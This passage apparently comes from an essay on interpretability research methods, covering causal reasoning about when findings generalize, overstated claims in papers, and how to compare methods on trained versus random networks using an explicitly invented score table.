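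An architecture's parts may also be the wrong units for dividing up a computation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) adds that designers can often spread one computation over several layers or squeeze several into one. The exact algebra of an attention head is then still correct, even if the head isn't a useful unit to explain.

Finally, people may stop using the architecture. If Heimersheim is right that the hardest step is understanding any capable language model at all, that risk could be well worth taking. The risk matters more to someone who needs to monitor whatever model a company releases in five years.

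### When a finding should carry over

Instead of hoping that a detailed finding generalizes, researchers can state what would have to be true for it to do so. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability should borrow the tools of causal inference for this purpose. They start from a distinction made by the computer scientist Judea Pearl between three kinds of question, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

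- Association: do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses?
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, which the model answered, would a certain change have made it refuse?

As with the earlier probes and patching experiments, finding that activations predict refusal doesn't establish that they cause it. Even if they can cause it, other activations may too.

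Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers to see how common this mismatch is. Roughly half had wording that readers could take as stronger than the evidence. The findings behind those claims could still be correct. The classification depended on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

Even the right kind of experiment may leave more than one explanation open. If positive reviews in the researcher's data are always about films and negative ones always about restaurants, no method can establish whether a direction represents sentiment, topic, or a mixture of the two. The finding should carry over to new data in which sentiment and topic are still paired this way, but may fail where they aren't. A researcher who has stated the assumption knows which new data to try.

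Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, prefer to judge methods by how well they do on practical tasks that stand in for the real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail on the goal. That seems right, but they admit that the counterfactual guarantees their alternative requires are exceptionally difficult to obtain, and they have not yet shown that their framework can predict failures in advance.

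Their examples concern new prompts and data, but the same reasoning applies to new architectures. The mistake on long lists comes from averaging over everything read so far. If the explanation is right, other networks that count brackets by averaging should make the same mistake, whatever their design. A recurrent network that keeps a running count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, should not make the mistake for this reason. Once detailed work on one architecture has identified the cause, researchers can choose which other architectures to test and predict the result for each. Either a shared mistake or a predicted difference can then support the explanation.

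### Comparing methods on trained and random networks

Researchers rarely have such a detailed explanation to guide them. More often they have two methods and a set of scores. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a researcher tries methods A and B on two architectures, each with trained and with random weights, and that higher scores are better:

| Method | Architecture | Trained | Random | Difference |
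|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| A | 2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| B | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

If the researcher reports only the trained networks and counts any score above 0.75 as a success, A succeeds on both architectures and B on neither. But A also succeeds on both random networks, so its success is about equally likely with or without learned structure, a likelihood ratio of about 1. Almost all of its score comes from something present before training. B scores lower, but on the first architecture it responds strongly to whatever training changed. Although A is more general, B gives much better evidence of learned structure where it works.

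How much better depends on how much the scores vary between random copies of the same network. If they typically differ by 0.02, A's advantage could easily be luck, while B's is ten times the usual variation. If they differ by only 0.002, A's advantage is probably real too. But it would still be a small part of the score, so a researcher who picked one of A's findings at random would have little reason to think it came from training.

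A may still be sound. Its usual test may be so easy that random networks do nearly as well as any network could, which would hide a real difference between trained and random ones. A therefore needs a harder test, such as a task whose concepts aren't already present in the input, as with the chess positions mentioned earlier. An even better test would be to run A on a network with a planted mechanism and count how many of the planted features A recovers. If A recovers most of them, the old test was the problem. If A instead reports equally plausible features that nobody planted, testing it on more architectures won't help.

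B needs different tests on its two architectures. On the first, the researcher should compare the trained network with random copies whose weights match it in size, to check that the difference isn't a side effect of larger weights. The researcher should then remove the structure B reports and see whether the network gets worse at the task the structure supposedly serves.

On the second architecture, B's score of 0.40 could mean that the network lacks the structure or that B can't detect it there. Planting the structure in a network of that architecture would help distinguish these explanations. If B then scores 0.70, the ordinary network probably does the task in some other way, and B's low score on it was correct. If B still scores 0.40, it doesn't work on the second architecture, but its result on the first is still valid.
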